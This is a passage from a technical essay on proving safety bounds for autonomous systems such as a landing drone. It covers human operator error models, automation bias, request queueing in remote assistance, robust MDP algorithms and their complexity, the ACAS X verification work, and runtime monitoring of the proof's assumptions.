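P(wrong approval) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

Here Δ is how much better it would be to refuse, and β is how closely the person's choices follow the stakes. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. At an error rate of 1%, βΔ is about 4.6. If tiredness halves β, the error rate rises to about 9%.

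People's choices do not always closely follow the probability of success. O'Brien and Arkin, in *An Analysis of Displays for Probabilistic Robotic Mission Verification Results*, asked 41 people whether they would send a robot or a human team on hypothetical high-risk missions. Verification software calculated each mission's probability of success. When it was 70%, 29 people chose to send the robot, and when it was 30%, 23 did. The missions also differed in their risks, so these choices are not enough to estimate β.

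Other missions were certain to succeed or certain to fail, so each had a correct decision. Participants who saw only detailed graphs got 5 of 27 of these decisions wrong, while those who also saw a short summary got 3 of 96 wrong. It made little difference whether the summary was a number, a bar or a symbol. This was a small study of mostly young people with brief training, but it suggests that error rates depend on the display as well as the person. With an error rate of 5 in 27, or about 19%, the drone's crash probability would be 0.52%, just above its limit.

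The noisy-rational model can also badly underestimate mistakes that come from a false belief, because it treats errors as random slips around a correct understanding. This matters for safety because an operator who has misunderstood the situation will confidently choose the wrong option, and higher stakes may only make the choice firmer.

### When the machine gives advice

A machine's advice can create such a belief. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias by giving 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

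The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's advice, so the advice helped on average. But the published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In those cases, the physicians were right 48 times (52%) before they saw its answer and only 31 times (34%) afterwards. Physicians who had a correct answer kept it less often when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one (8 of 23 cases) than when they saw no such support (23 of 25). The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so the questions with misleading sources may also have been harder.

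Treating the physician as an independent check on the AI would have underestimated how often both were wrong. The AI was wrong in 12.5% of decisions and the unaided physicians in 29.2%, so independent errors would coincide in about 3.7%. The AI and the physician's final answer were both wrong in 8.3%.

Automation bias can look negligible if its rate is calculated over all cases instead of only those where the AI is wrong. In a randomised trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's incorrect one in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so this happened in 10% of the cases where it was possible. A designer needs the 10% figure, because the 0.2% figure will rise if the AI gets worse.

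*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives a less favourable result for AI advice. Medical experts judged whether a value exceeded a threshold of 25%. In 560 assessments, they gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one 38 times and corrected a wrong judgement with its help 29 times. Time pressure did not change how often they followed wrong advice, but it seems to have made the resulting errors larger.

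Explaining a system's advice to operators may not stop bad advice from misleading them. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

The drone asks the operator only after the camera has reported an obstruction, so an operator who always deferred to the camera would never approve a bad landing. The greater danger is that operators may learn to distrust the camera, because false alarms outnumber real ones. If every landing needed approval, operators would also have to judge pads that the camera had wrongly reported as clear, and automation bias would lead them to approve these.

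### More requests than people can answer

Even an operator who answers quickly and correctly can only handle so many questions. The simplest queueing model has one operator, requests that arrive at random at an average rate λ, and answers that take a random time, with an average of μ answers per minute when the operator is busy. The average wait before the operator turns to a request is

λ / (μ(μ − λ)).

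An operator who needs 10 seconds per question can answer six a minute. If three questions arrive each minute, the average wait is 10 seconds. If 5.4 arrive, it is 90 seconds, so 80% more questions make the wait nine times as long. At six or more a minute, the average wait grows without limit.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights on major roads. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its driverless taxis there treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut caused a spike in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed responses, which contributed to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

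Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo does not give the number of requests, the number of people answering them or the waiting times, so outsiders can't calculate how overloaded the team was.

A backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a team can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive. After 30 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue at that point waits 15 minutes. If arrivals then drop to 30 a minute, the team needs another hour to clear the backlog.

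The order in which operators answer requests also matters. If an answer is useless after one minute, a team that answers the oldest requests first will soon be answering only cars that no longer need help. If the team dropped expired requests, it could still help about two thirds of the new ones in time.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that poor handling of such queues may have made delays longer than a staff shortage alone would explain. He labels this as speculation, along with the possibilities that the wireless network was down or that the cars rejected the advice they received. Waymo's later account supports the idea of a backlog but does not show whether the order in which operators answered requests made it worse.

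Smith mainly objects to what the cars did while they waited. Some appeared to stop in intersections and live traffic lanes, and some blocked one another. He argues that a car that pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver would not should arguably count as level 3 on the industry's automation scale, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4. His point also applies to the choice of fallback. One stopped car may be a minor nuisance, but a power cut makes many cars request help at once, so a fallback that is safe for one car may be unsafe for a fleet. A company that staffs for an average day may also have too few operators during such an event.

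Waymo is now giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but the cars will probably also make more of these decisions without the check. The safety of the change therefore depends on how often the check used to prevent a mistake. Waymo has not published that figure.

### Putting a person into a proof

To prove something about a system with an operator, an engineer has to describe the operator in a form that verification software can process. One way is to build a combined model:

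1. Give the operator a few states, such as idle, looking at a picture and finished.
2. Give each change of state a probability, or a range of probabilities.
3. Pair every state of the operator with every state of the machine, so that one combined state might be "drone hovering, operator looking".
4. Let the software calculate the probability of failure, or search for the policy that makes it lowest.

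Wang and Pinto describe a study that modeled a drone as an MDP and its operator as a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices. Software used the combined model to produce a controller for the drone.

Other researchers break the operator's task into small actions and add typical errors, such as skipping or repeating a step. Software then checks whether any of these errors can lead to an unsafe state. This method needs no error rates, but it also gives no probability of failure. Cognitive models, which simulate attention and memory, can produce errors that researchers did not add themselves, but their complexity makes them harder to verify.

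Of the twelve entries in Wang and Pinto's comparison of formal models, only one could handle probabilities, three could represent what the operator knows or believes, and none came with a complete set of tools. Simulation models handle random behaviour much better, but they do not produce proofs.

Beliefs matter because an operator can act sensibly on a false one. In one cited study, researchers modelled the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, and reproduced the conclusion that the pilots did not believe any of the signals on their displays. A similar problem arises if the drone sends an old picture and the operator thinks it is current. A model that contains only an error rate cannot represent this misunderstanding.

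Wang and Pinto also found that most operator models concern automation that performs a limited set of tasks, and far fewer concern autonomous systems that perceive and decide for themselves. Models based on random processes are easier to build than cognitive ones, but they transfer poorly to other tasks. Even for workload, the ratings for two separate tasks are usually not enough to determine the workload of doing both at once.

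A mathematically correct proof can still be misleading if its operator model is wrong. Suppose software searches for a safer policy for the drone, using a model that treats each answer as independent, with a 1% chance of a wrong approval. It will choose to have the drone ask two operators and land only if both approve, which the model predicts will reduce wrong approvals to 0.01%. But suppose operators never misjudge 95% of the pictures of obstructed pads, while the other 5% are so dark that each operator independently approves a fifth of them. The average error rate is still 1%, but both operators approve 0.2% of obstructed pads, 20 times as many as the model predicts. As with point estimates, a search for the best policy tends to pick one that looks better than it is because of such a mistake.

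### Whether people are too variable to model

Leveson and Thomas object to assigning failure probabilities to people because they do not think human failures are random. The experiments above give their objection some support. People reached the wrong decision 3% of the time when they had a summary of a robot's chances, and 86% of the time when a dangerous command appeared among routine ones. No single error rate describes human operators, and a rate measured on one task is weak evidence about another.

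But a guarantee does not require a prediction of what each person will do. It requires a limit on how much harm the person's answers can cause, and a safe fallback makes such a limit much easier to find. Since the drone diverts on silence, its designers need only an upper limit on e to bound its crash probability on the pad. With the other four numbers at their point estimates, the results are:

| Obstructed pads wrongly approved | Crash probability |
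|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 0.22% |
| 5% | 0.29% |
| 17.6% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 1.9% |

Operators could therefore be about 17 times worse than the designers expect before the drone reached its limit of 0.5%. But the designers still need an upper bound on e, since an operator who approved everything would cause far too many crashes.

They could also remove the operator and divert after every alarm. Per million approaches, this would prevent the 171 crashes that follow wrong approvals, but it would divert 26,460 more drones from clear pads, assuming operators now approve the landing after every false alarm. Compared with automatic diversion, the operators save deliveries but slightly increase the risk of a crash. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a crash does, but the company should not present the operators as an additional layer of safety.

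Wide bounds cannot produce a guarantee for every system. If Boeing had allowed for pilots who took more than ten seconds to respond, its analysis would have shown that a false activation of MCAS could be catastrophic. That would still have been useful, because Boeing would have learned before the first flight that the design relied too heavily on its pilots. I think the variability of human responses is therefore a reason to use wide bounds and better fallbacks rather than to leave people out of the analysis.

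The designers set the range for e at 0 to 5% by judgement, whereas they based their other four ranges on counts. The range has some support, because the operators have a single simple task and see real obstructions often enough to expect them. However, the dusk operators in the earlier example wrongly approved a fifth of the dark pictures, an error rate the range would not cover.

A test could replace some of this judgement. The designers could mix pictures of obstructed pads into the operators' normal work, without letting any answer reach a real drone. If operators refused all 59 such pictures, the designers could be 95% confident that e was below 5% under those conditions. The test would have to include dark pictures and show pictures both early and late in a shift, and one careful operator's results would not apply to the others.

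## Combining the sources and computing the guarantee

The drone's designers now have a range for each of their five numbers. To get a guarantee, they have to find the combination of values that makes a crash most likely and show that the crash probability at that combination is at most 0.5%.

### The drone's worst case

Four of the numbers are worst at the top of their ranges, because more obstructions, misses, wrong approvals or gusts all mean more crashes. The loss rate is worst at the bottom. A drone that hears nothing diverts, so the most dangerous link is the most reliable one. With every number at its worst, the formula gives

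1 − (1 − 0.002)(1 − 0.04[0.113 + 0.887 × 0.95 × 0.05]) ≈ 0.82%,

and the drone fails its requirement. (The designers use the exact upper end of 11.3% for the camera here. With the rounded 12%, the result would be 0.85%.)

In a million approaches, this worst case produces about 8,190 crashes instead of 2,170. The camera misses 4,520 of 40,000 obstructions, operators wrongly approve another 1,685 landings, and gusts cause 2,000 crashes, a few of them on obstructed pads.

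The evidence cannot rule out a crash rate above the limit, but this does not show that the drone is dangerous, since its estimated crash probability is still 0.22%. To find the weakest evidence, the designers can return one number at a time to its point estimate while keeping the others at their worst-case values.

| Number | Worst value | Point estimate | Bound if only this number returns to its estimate |
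|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructed pads, q | 4% | 2% | 0.51% |
| Missed obstructions, m | 11.3% | 5% | 0.58% |
| Wrong approvals, e | 5% | 1% | 0.68% |
| Gust crashes, g | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.72% |
| Lost exchanges, l | 5% | 10% | 0.81% |

No single improvement is enough for the drone to pass. If the designers extended the camera test to 1,000 approaches and found 50 misses, they could lower the limit on m to 6.6%, and the bound would fall to 0.64%. If they extended the site survey to 4,000 visits and found 80 obstructions, they could lower the limit on q to 2.5%, and the bound would fall to 0.59%. With both improvements, the bound would be 0.48%, and the drone would pass.

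Spending the whole budget on cameras would probably fail, however large the budget. With the obstruction rate q at 4%, the miss rate m would have to be below 2.9%, but the best estimate is 5%, and more tests would probably confirm that estimate. With m at 11.3%, q would have to be below 1.9%, also below its estimate.

More data about the radio link would hardly help here, because even a perfect link gives a bound of only 0.83%, or 0.48% after the other improvements. The designers can therefore assume in the proof that no exchange is lost, so the guarantee no longer depends on the weakly supported range for l.

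### How much confidence the bound deserves

The ranges for q, m and g come from three separate 95% intervals. Each has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so together they guarantee only 85% confidence that all three are right.

The drone does somewhat better than this because its bound uses only the upper limits, and the designers rounded two of them up. If q were 4%, there would be a 1.0% chance of finding so few obstructions in 500 visits. The corresponding chances are 2.5% for the camera and 1.1% for the gusts. These add up to 4.6%, so all three upper limits hold together with about 95% confidence. For the larger data sets that bring the bound down to 0.48%, the joint confidence is just under 95%, and the designers would need a little more data to reach 95%.

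None of this covers e, which rests on the designers' judgement, so the result is conditional. If operators wrongly approve at most 5% of obstructed pads, we have about 95% confidence that the crash probability is at most 0.82%. After the extra tests, the drone would pass as long as e was no higher than about 6.1%, which leaves very little room for error in the 5% assumption.

The improved bound also leaves a total of only about 0.025 percentage points for the causes of a crash that the formula omits. To show directly that crashes from these causes are rarer than that, the designers would need about 12,000 real landings without one.

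### Worst-case value iteration

For a task with five numbers and two decisions, one can write down the crash probability and inspect it. A drone that can circle, retry and change its route has too many possible histories to do this. Value iteration avoids listing them by keeping one number for each state, called its value. If the goal is to land safely, a state's value is the probability of eventually landing safely from that state.

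For an interval model, the robust version works as follows.

1. Give the goal the value 1 and every other state the value 0.
2. For each action in each state, sort the possible next states from lowest value to highest. Give each one the minimum probability its interval allows. Hand out the remaining probability in order, filling the worst state up to its maximum before moving on to the next.
3. Multiply each next state's probability by its value and add up the results. This is the worst-case value of the action.
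4. Give the state the value of its best action. States where the task has ended, such as "landed" or "crashed", keep their values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values hardly change.

Written as a formula, each round computes

Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over a of [ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) Vₙ(s′) ],

where U(s, a) is the set of distributions allowed after action a in state s.

In the earlier example from Badings and colleagues, the probability interval is [0.5, 0.8] for the good outcome and [0.2, 0.4] for the bad one. The minimums add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to assign. The second step adds 0.2 of this to the bad outcome, which brings it to its maximum, and the remaining 0.1 to the good outcome, whose worst-case probability is therefore 0.6.

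Now suppose a third outcome is possible. If a drone continues its approach, it lands safely with probability 0.5 to 0.8, has to go round and try again with probability 0.2 to 0.4, and crashes with probability 0 to 0.1. (This drone is far less reliable than the one in the main example.) It can instead divert, which succeeds with probability exactly 0.8. The worst probabilities for continuing are 0.5 for landing safely, 0.4 for going round and 0.1 for crashing.

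| Round | Worst-case value of continuing | Value of diverting | Value of the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.82 = 0.828 | 0.8 | 0.828 |
| Limit | 0.833 | 0.8 | 0.833 |

In the first round, diverting looks better because going round has no value yet. From the second round on, the calculation includes the drone's option to divert or try again after going round, so continuing becomes the better action.

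These values rise towards the true one, so the method can stop early without overstating the probability of success. The calculated probability of a crash also rises towards its true value, so stopping early gives a bound that is too low. Suilen and colleagues list several variants of ordinary value iteration that address such inaccuracies. Interval iteration, for example, computes both a lower and an upper limit and stops when they are close.

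The main alternative is policy iteration. It starts with any policy, computes that policy's worst-case value in every state, switches to better actions where they exist, and repeats until no switch helps.

### Rectangularity

The second step of the method finds the worst probabilities for one state and one action at a time. This is correct only if nature's choices are not linked, which makes the uncertainty set rectangular, or more precisely (s, a)-rectangular:

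U = the product of the sets U(s, a) over all states s and actions a.

Suilen and colleagues illustrate this with three unknown probabilities, two for different actions in the same state and one for an action in another state. If each can independently take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, the set is (s, a)-rectangular. If the second is always twice the first, the actions within a state are linked but the states are independent, so the set is s-rectangular. If the third must also equal the first, the set is non-rectangular.

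Treating linked probabilities as independent is safe, but, as with the low sun at the two pads, it can overstate the risk when one unknown affects many transitions in different directions. Suppose a drone has to brake before a wall and then hover in gusts. Extra mass makes braking harder but hovering easier. As the drone's unknown mass increases across its possible range, the chance of failing to brake rises steadily from 1% to 5%, and the chance of failing to hover falls from 5% to 1%. Whatever the mass, the drone fails about 6% of the time. A rectangular model allows the drone to be heavy while braking and light while hovering, which gives a worst-case failure probability of 9.75%.

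Designers who only want to check a policy they have already chosen can recover most of the difference by dividing the range of masses into slices, computing a rectangular bound for each slice and taking the highest. Two slices reduce the bound to 7.85%, and ten reduce it to about 6.3%. With several unknowns this takes much more computation, because ten slices for each of six unknowns make a million cases.

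If changing an unknown in one direction does harm everywhere, using a rectangular set does not weaken the guarantee. This is true of the landing drone, because a worse camera does harm on every approach.

### Why linked unknowns are hard

The problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) point out in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* that it is NP-hard even when the policy is fixed and only its worst case has to be computed.

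When each unknown probability affects many states, no known method for computing the guarantee avoids an exponential search in the worst case. Suppose an unknown p is the probability of turning left in one state and of turning right in the next. If the system earns a reward for turning left both times, it earns that reward with probability p(1 − p), which is zero only when p is 0 or 1. With enough rewards of this type, the lowest expected reward occurs when every unknown is either 0 or 1. Computing the guarantee then requires finding the worst combination of these values, and 50 unknowns have about 10¹⁵ combinations.

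Researchers have looked for sets that allow some links but remain manageable. Ho and colleagues mention factor models, in which a few causes determine all the probabilities, and k-rectangular sets, which couple different states in a limited way. They also cite a 2024 result that the two rectangular forms are essentially the only ones for which value iteration works without restrictions on the rewards.

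The s-rectangular form is usually less cautious than the (s, a)-rectangular form, because the worst probabilities cannot be chosen separately for each action. The best policy may then be randomized, which can be awkward to explain to a regulator. Computing it also used to be slow, but Ho and colleagues report algorithms that solve some common types of s-rectangular model several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial software, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than an ordinary MDP.

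Another type of linked set, which Grand-Clément calls "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice" in his introduction to the field, limits how many of the probabilities can deviate from their estimates. The landing drone would pass with a bound of 0.34% if at most one of its five numbers could be at its worst, but fail with a bound of 0.58% if two could. The designers cannot tell from their tests which limit is right, so they cannot use either to claim a pass.

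### New results on complexity

Rectangular models are tractable in practice, but the exact theory was incomplete until recently. Badings and colleagues wrote in 2023 that one can solve them in polynomial time for simple goals. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, notes that earlier results of this type covered approximate answers or special cases. He asks whether some policy's worst-case value reaches a given threshold exactly, for sets described by linear inequalities. (Future rewards count for less by a discount factor.)

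For (s, a)-rectangular sets, he shows that this question is in NP, so a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If the discount factor is fixed, policy iteration finds the solution in polynomial time. For s-rectangular sets, he shows only that a polynomial amount of memory is enough, although the computation may take a very long time. A polynomial-time method for the general question would also solve parity games, a type of game on a graph, in polynomial time, which researchers have long tried to do.

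The shape of the uncertainty set also affects how hard the guarantee is to compute. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, study sets that contain every distribution within some distance of an estimate. If the distance is the total change in the probabilities or the largest single change, policy iteration needs only a polynomial number of arithmetic operations at a fixed discount factor. If it is the ordinary straight-line distance, solving the problem exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. Researchers have been looking for an efficient way to solve the square-root problem since 1976.

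These obstacles apply to computing exact answers. An engineer who needs to know whether a crash probability is below 0.5% can usually accept an error of 0.001 percentage points. The algorithms by Ho and colleagues handle the straight-line distance quickly.

### When the system cannot see the state

Partial observability causes more serious difficulties. In 2023, Badings and colleagues knew of no complexity results for robust POMDPs. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, have since proved that solving robust POMDPs with rectangular sets is equivalent to solving games in which two players act with limited information, so decades of results about these games carry over.

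| Question about the best policy | System sees the state | System sees only observations |
|---|---|---|
| Can it avoid danger with certainty? | Linear time | Exponential time |
| Can it reach the goal with probability 1? | Linear time | Exponential time if nature sees everything, open if it does not |
| Can it avoid danger with at least a given probability? | Between polynomial time and NP | Undecidable |

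The last row is the most relevant to the drone, because the drone's requirement limits the crash probability. The general problem in that row is undecidable for ordinary POMDPs too, so the undecidability is not due to robustness.

Designers can often avoid the problem by limiting the policy's memory or by checking a policy they already have. If the policy is a fixed table that maps recent observations to actions, only nature's choices remain, and the worst case of a rectangular model is again easy to compute. The landing drone has such a policy, so a single formula was enough to bound its crash probability, although the formula does not show whether some other policy would be safer.

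### Tools and their limits

Suilen and colleagues name two programs, PRISM and Storm, that implement the algorithms for robust MDPs. In PRISM, a line for the drone's camera could look like this:

`[look] blocked & !looked -> [0.02,0.12] : (seen'=false) & (looked'=true) + [0.88,0.98] : (seen'=true) & (looked'=true);`

The user then asks for the best policy under either the worst or the best probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe how PRISM computes this policy by robust value iteration and can export it. In 2023 PRISM supported only intervals, and they listed other types of set and better scaling among the improvements needed.

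The main limit for all such tools is the number of states, which multiplies with every variable. A drone on a grid of 100 by 100 by 20 positions, with 50 battery levels and 10 wind conditions, has 100 million states. In the tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the largest stochastic game, a close relative of a robust MDP, had about 17 million states. One of the four basic engines they compared solved it in just under two minutes, using a compressed representation of the states, while the other three ran out of time.

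POMDP tools reached their limits much sooner. With an hour and 32 gigabytes of memory, PRISM could not refine its approximation of a small grid problem beyond a certain resolution. Storm ran out of memory on a refuelling problem. PAYNT, which searches for policies with a limited memory, timed out once the policy had more than five memory states. These were ordinary POMDPs with known probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues used default settings, which careful tuning can often improve on, but a designer will probably still have to simplify a partially observable system a good deal before any of these programs can analyse it.

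### Whether worst-case policies are too cautious

Critics object that robust models wrongly treat nature as an opponent. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on how the drone flies, so a policy that prepares only for the worst wind may be needlessly cautious.

The landing drone's bound supports the objection. The worst case requires all three of the drone's tests to have been misleadingly favourable. If q were 4%, m 11.3% and g 0.2%, the designers would have had about a 3 in a million chance of getting results as good as theirs. A Bayesian with flat priors for these three rates and e fixed at 5% would be roughly 95% sure that the crash probability was below the limit.

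Abate and colleagues keep the worst-case guarantee but add a way to choose among policies that share it. They call a policy best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every set of probabilities in the uncertainty set and better under some. In their example, one action leads to a state with a reward with probability ξ and another leads there with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0 and neither action works, so worst-case planning ranks them equally, although the second is better for every other value of ξ. With ξ at 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.9, the second action yields a total reward of 4.5, compared with 2.9 for the first.

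Abate and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case, and that finding one takes only slightly longer than standard robust value iteration. A delivery company might use such a policy if it did not want to assume anything about its radio link. Asking the operator twice is no better than asking once if the link loses every message, but if it loses 10% of exchanges independently, a second attempt cuts the diversions from clear pads after lost exchanges from 2,940 to 294 per million approaches. The second attempt would also cause about 17 more crashes, because more questions about real obstructions would reach operators, who sometimes approve the landing. The company should therefore consider crashes as well as deliveries when it judges its policies.

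The reply answers only part of the objection. The best-effort criterion only breaks ties between policies that are equally good in the worst case, so it never accepts a slightly worse worst case in exchange for better performance elsewhere. Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time in the worst case and 85% in a typical case, while another succeeds 79% of the time in the worst case and 99% in a typical case. The method still chooses the first, although most designers would prefer the second unless 79% was below their requirement.

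It would often make more sense to treat the worst case as a limit than to optimise it. The designers could choose a policy for its average performance and then check that its worst case meets the requirement. The drone's 0.82% would still fail the requirement, but the drone would not divert more often than safety requires.

### The ACAS X collision-avoidance system

The collision-avoidance system ACAS X is an example of this division of labour. The FAA developed it to succeed the system that airliners carry today. It can give pilots any of 16 vertical instructions, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

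Its developers chose the instructions by value iteration on an ordinary MDP. The model penalizes a near collision heavily and an instruction to the pilot lightly, so the system avoids giving instructions when it can. Value iteration produces a table of scores. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) explain in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that this table cannot be verified directly, because its 29 million regions give rise to at least half a trillion cases.

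Researchers instead proved theorems about safe regions, which are conditions on the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. The theorem that *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) quotes from the earlier work has the form

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol.

Here L is the condition for a safe region. If the aircraft start in a safe region, and the system gives a new instruction only when L holds for it, then no collision occurs, however often the cycle of instruction, acceleration and motion repeats. This guarantee covers every flight path that the assumptions allow and involves no probabilities.

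The system's specification assumes that a pilot responds to a first instruction within 5 seconds, accelerating by at least a quarter of gravity, and to a strengthened one within 3 seconds, accelerating by at least a third. The earlier proofs also assumed that the other pilot flew straight on at constant speed.

The pilot's response time matters a great deal. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same height and one pilot is told to climb. Accelerating at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft takes about 3 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, and then gains 25 feet every second. A pilot who starts after 10 seconds instead of 5, a delay the theorem does not cover, will be about 125 feet lower than planned, more than the 100 feet of separation the system is meant to protect.

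Cleaveland and colleagues relaxed the assumption about the other aircraft by modelling the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may change speed or direction, within limits, perhaps out of confusion. They proved that, in their models, there is always a manoeuvre from certain regions that avoids a near collision. This guarantee requires that the other aircraft not be the more agile of the two, since no strategy could guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft.

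The new theorems give a stronger guarantee about the other aircraft but a weaker one about one's own pilot. In the earlier work, any response that complied with the instruction was safe, whereas the game guarantees only that a safe response exists, and the pilot still has to choose it. Pilots also do not always comply with instructions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, although both had received instructions from their collision-avoidance systems, because one crew followed an air traffic controller who had told them to do the opposite.

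The proofs also revealed problems in the system itself. In a 2017 paper on the earlier theorem, Jeannin and colleagues compared the safe regions with the instructions of the then-current version of ACAS X and reported cases where they conflicted. Each conflict gives developers a specific encounter to examine, one that random simulation might never have produced.

The earlier proof of this kind took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022). The paper presents a method that automatically derives an explicit formula for the safe region from the aircraft's path. The formula is also useful beyond the proof, because a computer can evaluate it quickly for any particular encounter.

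## Checking the assumptions in operation

Suppose the drone's designers run the extra tests and lower their bound to 0.48%. A year later, dust has scratched the camera's lens, and the miss rate has risen from 5% to 20%. The proof is still correct, but it covers only miss rates up to 6.6%, so it no longer applies to this drone. Even with the other four numbers at their point estimates, the crash probability is now 0.51%.

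The knowledge of uncertainty that Badings and colleagues ask for can therefore go out of date. Khan and colleagues mention changes of payload, wear and battery depletion as ordinary reasons why a machine comes to differ from its model, and they list monitoring in operation among the main remedies in the studies they reviewed. A system's own actions can also make its model wrong. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes a robot that updates its model of the world after each task, because moving an object makes the old model inaccurate. The drone has a similar problem whenever it leaves a parcel on a pad where another drone will land.

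### What a monitor can observe

A monitor is a program or routine check that compares what happens in operation with an assumption of the proof. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each monitor, the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. The deadline matters because an alarm is useless if it comes too late for a safe response.

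Some assumptions are hard to monitor because nobody observes the quantities they describe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that engineers cannot directly monitor every property they have verified. They first have to work out which variables the system can observe, how much history it must keep, and when the observations would establish a violation.

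The drone can check the obstruction rate q, for example, by counting its camera's alarms, even though it cannot confirm whether a pad was obstructed. If q is at its limit of 2.5%, the camera reports an obstruction on about 5.3% of approaches, or 10.6 times in 200. If q rises to 10%, that increases to about 24 times in 200. An alert set at 17 or more reports in 200 approaches would go off about 4% of the time with q at the limit, and would miss a rate of 10% about 4% of the time. The alert would not show whether obstructions or false alarms had increased, so somebody would have to look at the pad. A dirty lens could also hide a real increase by making the camera miss more obstructions.

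### Comparing a count with its limit

The original camera test gave an upper limit of 11.3% for the miss rate. To check that limit, the designers need to fly the drone toward obstructed pads again. They should stage these flights rather than wait for misses in service, because each miss in service is a crash. They can put a foam box on a pad, let the drone approach, and stop it before it lands.

Suppose they do this 50 times and accept a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. They need the smallest number k for which

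P(k or more misses in 50 | miss rate 11.3%) ≤ 5%.

| Alarm at | False alarms if the true rate is 11.3% | Chance of overlooking a true rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 misses | 5.1% | 44% |
| 11 misses | 2.2% | 58% |
| 12 misses | 0.9% | 71% |

The alarm should therefore sound at 11 misses. But a camera that misses 20% of obstructions would pass this check more often than not, so a pass is weak evidence that the camera is still good. With 200 approaches and an alarm at 31 misses, both error rates would be about 4%.

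A tighter limit on the miss rate makes a bad camera easier to detect. The improved proof requires a miss rate of at most 6.6%, so the alarm should sound at 7 or more misses in 50. A camera exactly at the limit would then trigger a false alarm 4.5% of the time, and one with a true miss rate of 20% would go undetected only 10% of the time. Smaller changes are still hard to detect. If the miss rate rose to 11.3%, the crash bound would go back up to 0.59%, but the alarm would fail to sound about two times in three.

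Repeating a check also raises the chance of a false alarm. A monthly check with a 2.2% false-alarm rate has a 23% chance of producing at least one in a year.

### Catching a change sooner

A fixed check starts again from nothing each month and forgets any misses just before. Sequential change detection instead updates a running score after every trial. The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. To notice a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 20%, the designers could use it like this:

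1. Start the score at zero.
2. Add 8 points for each missed obstruction and subtract 1 for each detected one, but never let the score fall below zero.
3. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 24.

The points reflect how strongly each result favours the higher rate. A miss is 4 times as likely at a rate of 20% as at 5%, while a detection is 0.84 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are roughly in the proportion 8 to −1.

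If the camera still misses 5% of obstructions, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 1,080 obstructed approaches. If the miss rate has risen to 20%, the alarm comes after about 27 obstructed approaches on average, and at 11.3% it comes after about 87. Designers whose proof allowed a miss rate of up to 11.3% would get alarms while the proof still held, and would have to raise the threshold or treat the alarms as early warnings.

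A simpler method is a sliding window, which uses only the latest results. Suppose the camera misses 50 obstructions in its first 1,000 approaches and then, with the scratched lens, 10 in the next 50. The exact 95% interval from all 1,050 results has an upper limit of about 7.3%, far below the new rate of 20%. The interval from the last 50 results runs from 10% to 34% and so includes the new rate. Shortening the window makes it react faster to a change but widens the intervals, even when nothing has changed.

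### Intervals that widen again

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, offer a method that keeps an interval for each transition and updates it as data arrive. Each interval has a strength n, the number of earlier trials it counts for. After N new trials with k events, each end of the interval moves to

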